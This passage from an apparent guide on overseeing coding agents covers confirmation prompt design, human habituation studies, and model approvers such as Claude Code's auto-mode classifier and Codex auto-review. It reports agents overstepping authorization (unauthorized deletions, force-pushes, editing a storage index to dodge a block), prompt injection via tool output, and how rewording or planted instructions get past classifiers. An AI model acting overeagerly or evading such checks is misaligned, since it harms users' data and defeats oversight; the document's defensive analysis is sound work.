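A checksum is a short value computed from all the entries in a column, and it will almost certainly change if any entry does. It catches a migration that keeps every booking but overwrites the dates. The copy contains real customers' details, so the agent receives only the counts and the names of any columns that changed. With invented numbers, the owner might see this:

| | Before | Agent's first version | Corrected version |
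|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in bookings | 18,240 | 18,019 | 18,240 |
| Rows in customers | 9,115 | 9,115 | 9,115 |
| Rows in payments | 17,802 | 17,802 | 17,802 |
| Bookings with a contact email | – | 18,019 | 18,019 |

The first version loses 221 bookings, so the job blocks it. In the corrected version, the agent adds an empty email column to the existing table and fills it in wherever a customer record exists. The telephone bookings stay in the table without an email address.

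Customers will have made new bookings by the release, so the production counts won't match the ones from the copy. The release job first confirms that the migration file still has the same fingerprint as in the trial. In PostgreSQL, it can then open a transaction, lock the tables, count the rows, run the migration and count again, committing only if the two counts match. Customers who are booking at that moment wait until it finishes. In MySQL, the old table would be gone before the second count, so the job would have to rely on the trial and a fresh backup.

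## Asking a person to confirm

The corrected migration keeps all 18,240 bookings, but 221 of them will have no contact email. The release job can count those bookings but can't determine whether the missing emails matter. The owner may know that the staff phone these customers anyway, or that next week's reminders will go out only by email. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that one reason agents need human approval is that some decisions depend on things the user knows but never wrote down, which even a perfect model can't work out.

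A confirmation is useful only if the right person sees the real consequence, can refuse, and approves exactly what will run. Many command-line tools ask for a "y" before they delete something, but an agent can type the "y" itself, so the request has to reach the person through something the agent can't operate, such as a web page that requires the owner's login. An employee at the front desk may have that login but not know what a migration is. Operators of the Therac-25 pressed "proceed" when the screen showed a false dose. An owner who has announced the new version for six o'clock can refuse only in theory. If the agent edits the migration file after the owner clicks "yes", the owner hasn't approved the version that will run.

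### How people answer routine prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 99. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they read plans. The difference between the two rates doesn't measure how well users spot danger, because people reject plans for many reasons, including taste.

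Developers' own accounts also suggest that many prompts get little attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked similar and "I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so the real share of careful readers is probably lower.

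In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the danger is visible in the request. The Prisma command that emptied a developer's production database, for example, had a name that suggested a harmless comparison.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

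Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A model that judged the same commands blocked 89% of them.

With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. A bigger problem is that the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and knew less about which commands were normal there. An owner looking at a live database would probably take more care. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual. The decline over a session is also uncertain, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The 17% and the 5% therefore come from different people, and some of those who got through fifty prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

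Anthropic sells the product whose automatic approval did better, and it published the result when it announced that this mode would become the default. For all these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that the booking company's owner would catch. But even if the owner caught three times that share, most dangerous commands would still get through.

People did much better in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, where those who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the overeager ones. They answered only 18 prompts, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. The task didn't require the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling or to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 20.6% of this group allowed the post and 88.2% allowed the call. The two studies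 differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but Yan's results fit the idea that people refuse more often when there are few prompts and the consequences are obvious.

Participants in all three of Yan's groups felt about equally in control, although the groups differed in how many overeager actions they blocked. An owner's sense of control is therefore weak evidence that the prompts work.

Older research on security warnings found the same weakness. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises findings that few Android users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2018 study that used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to follow how people tune out repeated warnings. But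 the design of a warning also matters. Wang and colleagues recount that more people heeded browser warnings after researchers simplified the language, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic.

People who review finished code have more time than people answering a prompt, but their scrutiny also declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for requests from GitHub Copilot and by 3.8 for requests from Devin, another coding agent. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more and the rest approved less. Some of this could be justified trust in better agents, but the paper's analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments suggests habituation. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and having someone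 else check long runs of approvals. The booking company has only one owner and can't rotate reviewers, so keeping the number of prompts low is more important there.

### What agent products show and offer

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, using public documentation, and found that 15 of them stop to ask for approval. What the person then sees varies widely:

| What the person sees | Examples |
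|---|---|
| Little more than "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
| The text of the command | Claude Code's prompts for shell commands |
| The request and why it is risky | Gemini CLI, when the agent asks for wider permissions |
| The changes to a file | Claude Code's file edits, Devin's pull requests |
| A plan for the whole job | Devin |

Confirmation prompts show the most information for file edits and plans, and the least for single commands, which are by far the most frequent reason for a prompt. This difference may be one reason people reject plans much more often than commands, though Anthropic's figures can't confirm it. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files, and in 31 of them a contributing factor was a prompt that showed a command but not its effects.

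The answers a prompt offers also matter. The most common way to reduce the number of prompts is an "always allow" option, and each use permanently widens what the agent can do without asking. Wang and colleagues found only two products that let the person narrow the permissions again. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the person edit a command before approving it, and Devin accepts comments on its plan. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and likewise finds large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

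In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they use "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The paper's system, ConLeash, keeps the button but limits each click to requests within a specific boundary, such as one set of files, instead of allowing everything the tool can do. The study is small, but the booking company can easily copy the idea. If the owner clicks "always allow" when the agent asks to run the tests, the permission should cover that test command in the project folder, not every shell command.

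### Giving the reviewer more information

Hossain and colleagues measured the benefit of better information when an action looks harmless alone but completes something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

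The team recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each one of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, six harmless and six that violated the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient, and the third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps. The last screen, which the team calls a consequence ledger, contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined effect in a sentence or two: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It also quoted the original instructions and linked the statement to the steps behind it, but left the participant to decide whether the action broke the rules.

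| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last, but 22.5 of those points came from adding facts. Whether assembling the facts helps further, the study's main question, remains uncertain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 7.9 points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Only twenty people used each screen, and one person's twelve answers carry less information than answers from twelve different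 people would. The team also hadn't registered its analysis in advance.

The ledger didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed to explain how one file led to another and then to a third.

All four screens would probably do worse in daily use. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which keeps people alert, whereas an owner might see one unsafe request in several hundred. The ledger also had the advantage that its statements were always correct. In practice, a monitoring program has to work out the consequence, and the person may trust a wrong statement because it sounds definite. When the team tested its own monitor separately on 120 violating requests, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence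 to decide on the other six.

Participants also took twice as long per decision with the ledger as with the short description, and rated the work as considerably more demanding. At 33 seconds each, sixty prompts a day would take 33 minutes, and few people would keep reading them properly. Prompts this detailed are therefore realistic only if there are few of them.

### Designing a confirmation

A prompt is worthwhile when the answer depends on something that only the owner knows. If the answer would always be yes, an allow rule can replace the prompt, and if it would always be no, the release job should block the action. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code produced 84% fewer prompts when it ran commands in a sandbox, because most commands could then run without approval. But even after handing most approvals to a model, Anthropic recommends that people review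 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, a category that includes the booking company's live migration.

One prompt should cover one decision. The owner can approve the backup, the table lock and the new column together, because nobody would want only two of the three. The agent also shouldn't leave its only confirmation until the end of the job. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since an early mistake can otherwise spoil everything after it. For a live database, a confirmation at the end would also come too late to prevent anything.

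The confirmation prompt should describe the command's effects, using facts from a source other than the agent. If the agent has mistaken production for staging, a description it writes will contain the same mistake. The release job has already checked which environment the server belongs to and tried the migration on a copy, so it can fill in the target and the row counts. The prompt should also mark what is unknown, because an empty line could mean either that a test found no problem or that nobody ran the test.

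Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the person can undo an action. The word "reversible" isn't enough, because removing the new column might take a minute and lose only the copied email addresses, while restoring last night's backup would lose a day of bookings. An owner may accept the first risk without much thought but postpone the release because of the second.

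Some services require typed input before a destructive action. GitHub, for example, asks for a repository's name before deleting it. Typing takes longer than clicking and makes the person look at the name. None of these studies measured how well this works, and there is no reason to think that people can't get used to it too. An owner who types "production" every week could start doing it without thinking. Typed confirmation is best kept for the few actions that would permanently destroy data, and the text should be something the owner has to read off the screen, such as the number of rows that would be deleted.

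An approval should apply to exactly what the owner saw. Hossain and colleagues cite work on "approval laundering", in which the action someone approves differs from the one the harness runs. The release job can prevent this by storing the approval with the migration file's fingerprint, the target and the results of the trial. If any of these changes, the approval is void and the job prompts the owner again. Three new customer bookings in the meantime shouldn't trigger another prompt, or the owner will learn to click through it. An expiry time covers changes that the job doesn't track.

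A refusal needs the same care. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether its new approach still respected those refusals. The researchers therefore recommend separate answers for rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. At the booking company, the owner could choose between sending the migration back for changes and stopping the release. If the owner stops the release, the release job should reject all further requests until the owner lifts the block, because the agent might not follow an instruction to stop.

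Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since the person may only be tired or facing a deadline. For example, a person's approval of ten migrations does not justify the release job running the eleventh without asking.

### A poor prompt and a better one

Suppose the release job simply shows the owner the command it is about to run:

```
The release job wants to run:

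    psql "$DATABASE_URL" -f migrations/0042.sql

[Yes]    [Yes, and don't ask again]    [No]
```

The variable DATABASE_URL doesn't show which database the command will change, and the file name doesn't show what it will do. A database expert would have to open two other files to find out. The owner can only guess. The middle button would let every later migration run without a prompt.

A better prompt uses what the release job already knows:

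```
Add a column to the LIVE bookings database?

You asked for:   "Add a column to the bookings table and release
                 the new version"
Target:          production (confirmed by the database server)
Effect:          adds a contact email to 18,019 of 18,240 bookings
                 221 bookings will have NO email, because they have
                 no customer record
Trial run:       on a copy of the 20:40 backup
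                 no bookings lost, no existing data changed
To undo:         remove the column (about one minute)
                 restoring the backup would lose bookings made
                 after 20:40
Not tested:      how long customers will be unable to book

[Send back for changes]    [Stop the release]    [Add the column]

Covers migration 0042 only. Expires at 21:20.
```

Only the line about the 221 bookings needs the owner's judgement, so it includes the number and the reason. Each button is labelled with its action, which makes it harder to click the wrong one out of habit. Someone with more technical knowledge should be able to open the migration file and the trial's results from the same page. The owner sees this screen only after the job's own checks have passed, so they aren't asked to approve a migration that would delete bookings or run on the wrong server.

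The figures come from the copy, and production may differ slightly by the release. The prompt is also longer than the poor one, and an owner who sees the same layout every week may skim it. If that becomes a problem, the job could put anything unusual at the top, such as missing values or an untested step.

### How many dangerous commands still run

A short calculation shows what the owner gains from asking less often. The number of dangerous commands that run each month is:

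commands that run without a prompt + commands that reach the owner × (1 − share the owner refuses)

Both terms count only the dangerous commands. As an invented example, suppose the agent proposes 1,200 commands a month (60 on each of 20 working days) and 0.5% of them, or six, are dangerous. The table uses 13.6% as the share the owner refuses with routine prompts, taken from Anthropic's testers, and 75.8% as the share with informative prompts, taken from Hossain and colleagues' ledger. The two studies tested different people on different requests, so these rates only illustrate the effect.

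| Setup | Prompts a month | Dangerous commands that run without a prompt | Dangerous commands that reach the owner | Share refused | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every command | 1,200 | 0 | 6 | 13.6% | 5.2 |
| Ask about 20, allow the rest | 20 | 5 | 1 | 75.8% | 5.2 |
| Ask about 20, check the rest with interlocks that stop 4 of 5 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 75.8% | 1.2 |

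If every command needs approval and each decision takes 16.3 seconds, as with the short description in the ledger study, the owner spends 5.4 hours a month on prompts and still lets about five dangerous commands through. Cutting the prompts to 20 reduces the time to about 11 minutes, even with the slower, more informative screen. But if the other commands run without approval, the company is no safer than before, because five dangerous ones run without the owner seeing them. This is roughly what happens when someone tired of prompts clicks "always allow" for the shell.

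The third setup is safer mainly because of the interlocks. If the owner refused only 13.6% of dangerous requests there too, the total would rise from 1.2 to 1.9, still far below 5.2. An owner who never made a mistake would lower it only to 1.0, because one dangerous command gets past the interlocks without a prompt. To get below 1.0, the company needs a better check on the other 1,180 commands, and it can't ask the owner to do the checking.

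## Letting a model approve routine commands

A second model can check the 1,180 commands a month that the booking company's owner never sees. Some developers built their own approver. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, wrote a hook that sent each pending action to a small model, let routine ones run and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Zhou shelved the project when Claude Code got a similar feature, auto mode. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026.

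Anthropic and OpenAI both turned to model approvers because people who tire of approval prompts switch them off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users of OpenAI's Codex who gave the agent full access to their machines. Others, including a sizable minority inside OpenAI, had allowed every command that begins with `python`, which can do almost anything. A model approver doesn't have to be very good to be an improvement for these users, because they would otherwise have no check at all.

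### Three tiers and two readings

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run at once. So do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review and undo them with Git.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether the action may run. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

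Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists later exceptions to the second tier. Edits to Git's internal folder, the shell's start-up files and Claude Code's own settings now go to the classifier.

At the booking company, the agent could read the old migrations and write a new one without any check. The classifier would then decide whether the agent could run the new one on staging.

The classifier first reads a command and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most commands pass this reading, so the delay stays short. If the classifier flags a command, it rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the two readings, so the server can reuse most of its earlier computation.

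### What the classifier gets to see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands and edits, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a command, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Claude Code also removes command output and the contents of files the agent has read, because planted instructions usually arrive that way. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the project's passwords to a website, the classifier sees a command that the user never requested, but not the instruction behind it.

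Anthropic also tried two alternative inputs for the classifier. It did worse on a set of real overeager actions when the input included the agent's messages and the command output. When the input contained only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Hiding the output often prevents the classifier from checking facts. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. It also can't read a script that was in the project before the session began, which probably helps explain why auto mode stopped so little hidden damage in the comparison with Caper.

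Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the facts it lacked. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and reports any uncommitted work to the classifier. Before a push, it also checks whether the destination is public. A hook can attach other facts to a command's result, such as which environment a database address belongs to. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, the project's file of instructions for the agent, so anyone who can change that file can influence both the agent and the classifier.

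### How the classifier reads consent

The classifier treats anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it. A message like "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. Anthropic has the classifier apply its rules in a fixed order:

- **Hard blocks** always apply. The built-in one covers sending data such as code or secrets to outsiders.
- **Soft blocks** cover other dangerous actions, including production migrations and force-pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared Git repository.
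- **Exceptions** lift a soft block for actions that are usually harmless, such as installing packages the project already lists.
- **Explicit consent** lifts a soft block if the user described this exact action.

A user authorizes a force-push by asking for it on a specific branch, as in "force-push this branch." Neither "clean up the repo" nor "you can force-push" is specific enough, because the first doesn't mention a force-push and the second doesn't specify a branch. Consent normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new message from the user.

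The booking company's owner asked the agent to "release the new version" but didn't mention migrating the production database, so the classifier should block a migration if the agent tries to run one. To lift the block, the owner would have to write something like "run migration 0042 on the production bookings database".

A user can also forbid actions in conversation. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user withdraws the ban. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the ban is lost if this removes the message containing it. A deny rule in the settings is safer for anything that must never happen.

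In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as permission. For example, one user wrote "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push.

Auto mode gives a lot of weight to whatever arrives as a user message. *Ajar* (2026) tested its verdicts on chosen commands by instructing the agent to propose them. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every command, so the researchers had to move it elsewhere to get a meaningful test. Helper agents create a similar problem, because a helper receives the main agent's instructions as though a user had written them. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the assignment before the helper starts and review the helper's work before the main agent reads its report.

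### What happens after a block

The agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. If the classifier fails to give a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the command.

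The limit matters because an agent that rewords a blocked command gives the classifier another chance to be wrong. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous commands and judges each attempt independently. The agent would get a dangerous command through within three attempts 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), and within ten attempts 84% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because the classifier will often block the second wording for the same reason as the first.

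An unattended run has no user to ask. When auto mode came out, Claude Code ended such a run once it reached the limit. It now refuses the command but lets the agent continue, so the agent can keep trying. The owner should review the blocked actions after any overnight job.

### Anthropic's measurements

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first reading alone and for the whole process:

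| Test | First reading alone | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second reading removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's employees, and the default rules may suit their work better than other people's.

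The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. With so few cases, a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30% would fit the result. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first reading and to decide what the classifier should see, so the miss rate might be higher on a fresh set.

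In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with planted dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. Its classifier did equally well early and late in a session. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like sensible problem-solving. An approver that refused everything would also have scored 100%, and Anthropic gave no false-block rate for this test.

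Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, drawn from accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

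These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. More importantly, users chose the mode themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure and checks each command by hand. If many people do this, the manual sessions contain the riskier work, which would produce a gap between the modes even if both kinds of approval were equally good.

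Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the surrounding system. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

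The results on unseen attacks are good evidence that the classifier improved beyond the examples Apollo had shared. The 7% figure is weak evidence about everyday work, as Anthropic acknowledges, because Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier and they were more malicious than anything Claude would attempt unprompted.

### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 without Anthropic's involvement. It focused on requests with a clear goal but an unclear target or scope. Its 128 prompts asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete Git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files, all in simulated systems. A fixed rule defined which objects each prompt authorized the agent to change. Right next to those objects were similar ones that the agent had to leave alone, some of which belonged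 to other people.

The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond its authorization. Auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 19.8% of the authorized changes.

Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits that the classifier never saw. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it often deleted entries from `objects.json`, the list of files in the simulated storage service. This result depends partly on the simulation, because deleting a line from a project file wouldn't normally remove anything from a real storage service. But it could in a Terraform project, once someone applied the edited configuration.

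The file edits explain only some of the errors. Of the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. It usually allowed commands that named a single wrong target, and blocked those with many targets somewhat more often. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to how much a command affects rather than whether the user may change that particular object. Judging whether the user may change it would require ownership information, but auto mode removes the command output that would contain it.

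On targets marked as production, auto mode blocked 25.3% of unauthorized actions, compared with 11.9% on other targets. But it also blocked 34.8% of authorized actions, compared with 9.2% on other targets. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely without any approval.

A model graded the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 44. The team warns against comparing its miss rates directly with Anthropic's 17%, because it built its tasks around the boundary of what the user had authorized. The classifier has also changed since April. An owner who names every target exactly can hope for a miss rate closer to Anthropic's, but the team's stress test is the better guide for a shared server and requests like "clean up the old ones".

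### How Codex decides what to review

Automatic review in Codex begins with a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit the project folder and run commands there, but it has no network access. A reviewer model replaces the person who would otherwise approve any step outside these limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these requests reach the reviewer:

- shell commands that need wider permissions than the sandbox gives them
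- network connections that the sandbox blocks
- edits to files outside the permitted folders
- calls to outside tools whose settings require approval
- visits to a new website in the agent's browser

Anything the sandbox already allows runs without review. Codex still asks the user before the agent operates a desktop application. If the user has turned off all approval requests, nothing is sent to the reviewer.

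Codex would send the booking company's staging migration to the reviewer, because the database is on another server. Like auto mode, though, it would let file edits through without review, including edits to the website's source code.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the volume with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. People approve nearly everything, so this mostly shows that the reviewer rarely obstructs them.

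Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer sees command output and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself. This access should help it find out who owns a job before the agent cancels it, but exposes it to instructions planted in the output. OpenAI acknowledges that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran each of 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer and in 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off, so the test reveals little about how much protection auto mode adds. It also doesn't establish which reviewer should be given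 more information. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result in another way. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

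### Ten dangerous commands among 10,000

As with CARE, most of auto mode's blocks may be mistakes if dangerous commands are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous (an invented figure) and the March error rates apply. The classifier would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless commands (0.4%) and about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones.

The table repeats this calculation for the first reading alone, and for a less careful agent that proposes 50 dangerous commands:

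| Approver | Dangerous commands | Mistaken blocks | Correct blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading alone | 10 | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Whole process | 10 | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Whole process | 50 | 40 | 41.5 | 8.5 | 51% |

In the first two rows, the second reading prevents about 809 mistaken blocks but adds one miss. That is a reasonable trade if the agent can't do much damage, but a poor one if the missed command could delete the only copy of the bookings.

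When only 17% of blocks are correct, an owner who reviews the blocked commands will soon expect each one to be harmless, and may approve a dangerous one along with the rest. Describing the company's servers and services in auto mode's settings should reduce the mistaken blocks, because the classifier otherwise treats nearly everything outside the project as external to the company.

Any such change can also make the reviewer reject requests it used to allow. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) reports on a model reviewer that blocked every forbidden effect but kept rejecting some lawful requests. It recommends choosing a set of lawful requests in advance and checking after each change that the reviewer still allows all of them. For the booking company, the set could include running the tests, migrating staging and pushing to the agent's own branch.

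### When the approver makes the same mistake as the agent

Auto mode's classifier and the agent it checks are both Claude models. If they learned from similar data, they may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. For example, the agent might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history, and the classifier might agree. Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses is consistent with this concern, as is the CARE experiment, in which a model released flagged commands that it had written itself.

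Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. The agent is under pressure to finish the task, so it may treat a refusal as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic's classifier also works from different information, because it does not receive the agent's reasoning. Both replies are plausible, and they apply best when the agent goes too far in pursuing its task. They are weaker when the agent misunderstands the user's words, because both models read those words.

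Replacing the model with a person doesn't necessarily help. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 planted commands that auto mode let through. People may well make different mistakes from a model, but someone clicking through routine prompts catches too few of the commands the model misses.

A different model might make different mistakes, and recent versions of Claude Code let the user choose which model classifies commands. None of these studies measured how often different models make the same mistakes. A direct test would give the same dangerous commands to reviewers from several companies and count how many all of them missed. Fixed checks, such as a database server that rejects the agent's login, are more reliably independent.

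An agent that deliberately hid its aims would be harder to catch. Anthropic argues that a classifier can still catch it if its action breaks a rule, regardless of the agent's reasoning. OpenAI warns against relying on automatic review for this, because the agent could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

### Current defaults and what to leave to the owner

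Most people no longer get Claude Code's approval prompts by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider. Sessions still start in manual mode for organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Unattended runs from a script also start in manual mode, and they refuse any command that needs approval unless a rule or program grants it. Users who chose another mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

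The booking company's owner may therefore have a model approving commands without having chosen this. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes in person still applies. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. Its August results are consistent with this, because they compared the classifier with people clicking through prompts.

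The owner can keep auto mode for routine work and add an "ask" rule for the command that starts the release job. Claude Code applies such rules before the classifier, so the owner gets a prompt even if the classifier would have allowed the command. But the rule matches only the command's wording, and the agent could write the same command another way, so the release job should still require the owner's approval on its own page.

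In the safest setup from the previous section's example, 1.2 dangerous commands still ran each month. Of these, 1.0 passed the interlocks without a prompt, and the owner approved the other 0.2 by mistake. If a model checks whatever the interlocks allow and misses 17% of the dangerous commands, the total falls to about 0.4. With the stress test's miss rate of 70.3%, it falls only to about 0.9. Both figures assume that the model is no worse at catching the commands that interlocks miss than at catching other dangerous commands. In the better case, the owner's mistaken approvals account for more than half of the dangerous commands that still run.

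## Requiring explicit approval before anything is published or deployed

The booking company's agent can edit the website with only a model checking its commands, and customers won't notice until somebody releases the new version. Publishing and releasing therefore need their own approval from a person, even when the work behind them needed none.

### Where the boundary lies

The boundary separates systems that only the company uses from anything that outsiders can see or depend on. An agent can cross it in several ways:

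| Action | Who sees or depends on the result | What nobody can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Push code to a public repository | Anyone on the internet | Copies of the code and its history |
| Publish a software package | Every project that installs it | Versions already installed |
| Release to production | All customers | Bookings and payments that went wrong in the meantime |
| Change a public page | Visitors and search engines | Decisions people made after reading it |
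| Message customers | Everyone on the list | The message |

Outsiders may act on a published mistake immediately, whereas one that stays inside the company can often be caught a day later without much harm. Restoring the old version doesn't retrieve what outsiders have copied. A Git push also sends earlier commits, not just the current files. If the agent commits a password and deletes it in a later commit, pushing to a public repository publishes both commits. Anyone who downloads them has the password, so the company must change the password even if it deletes the repository.

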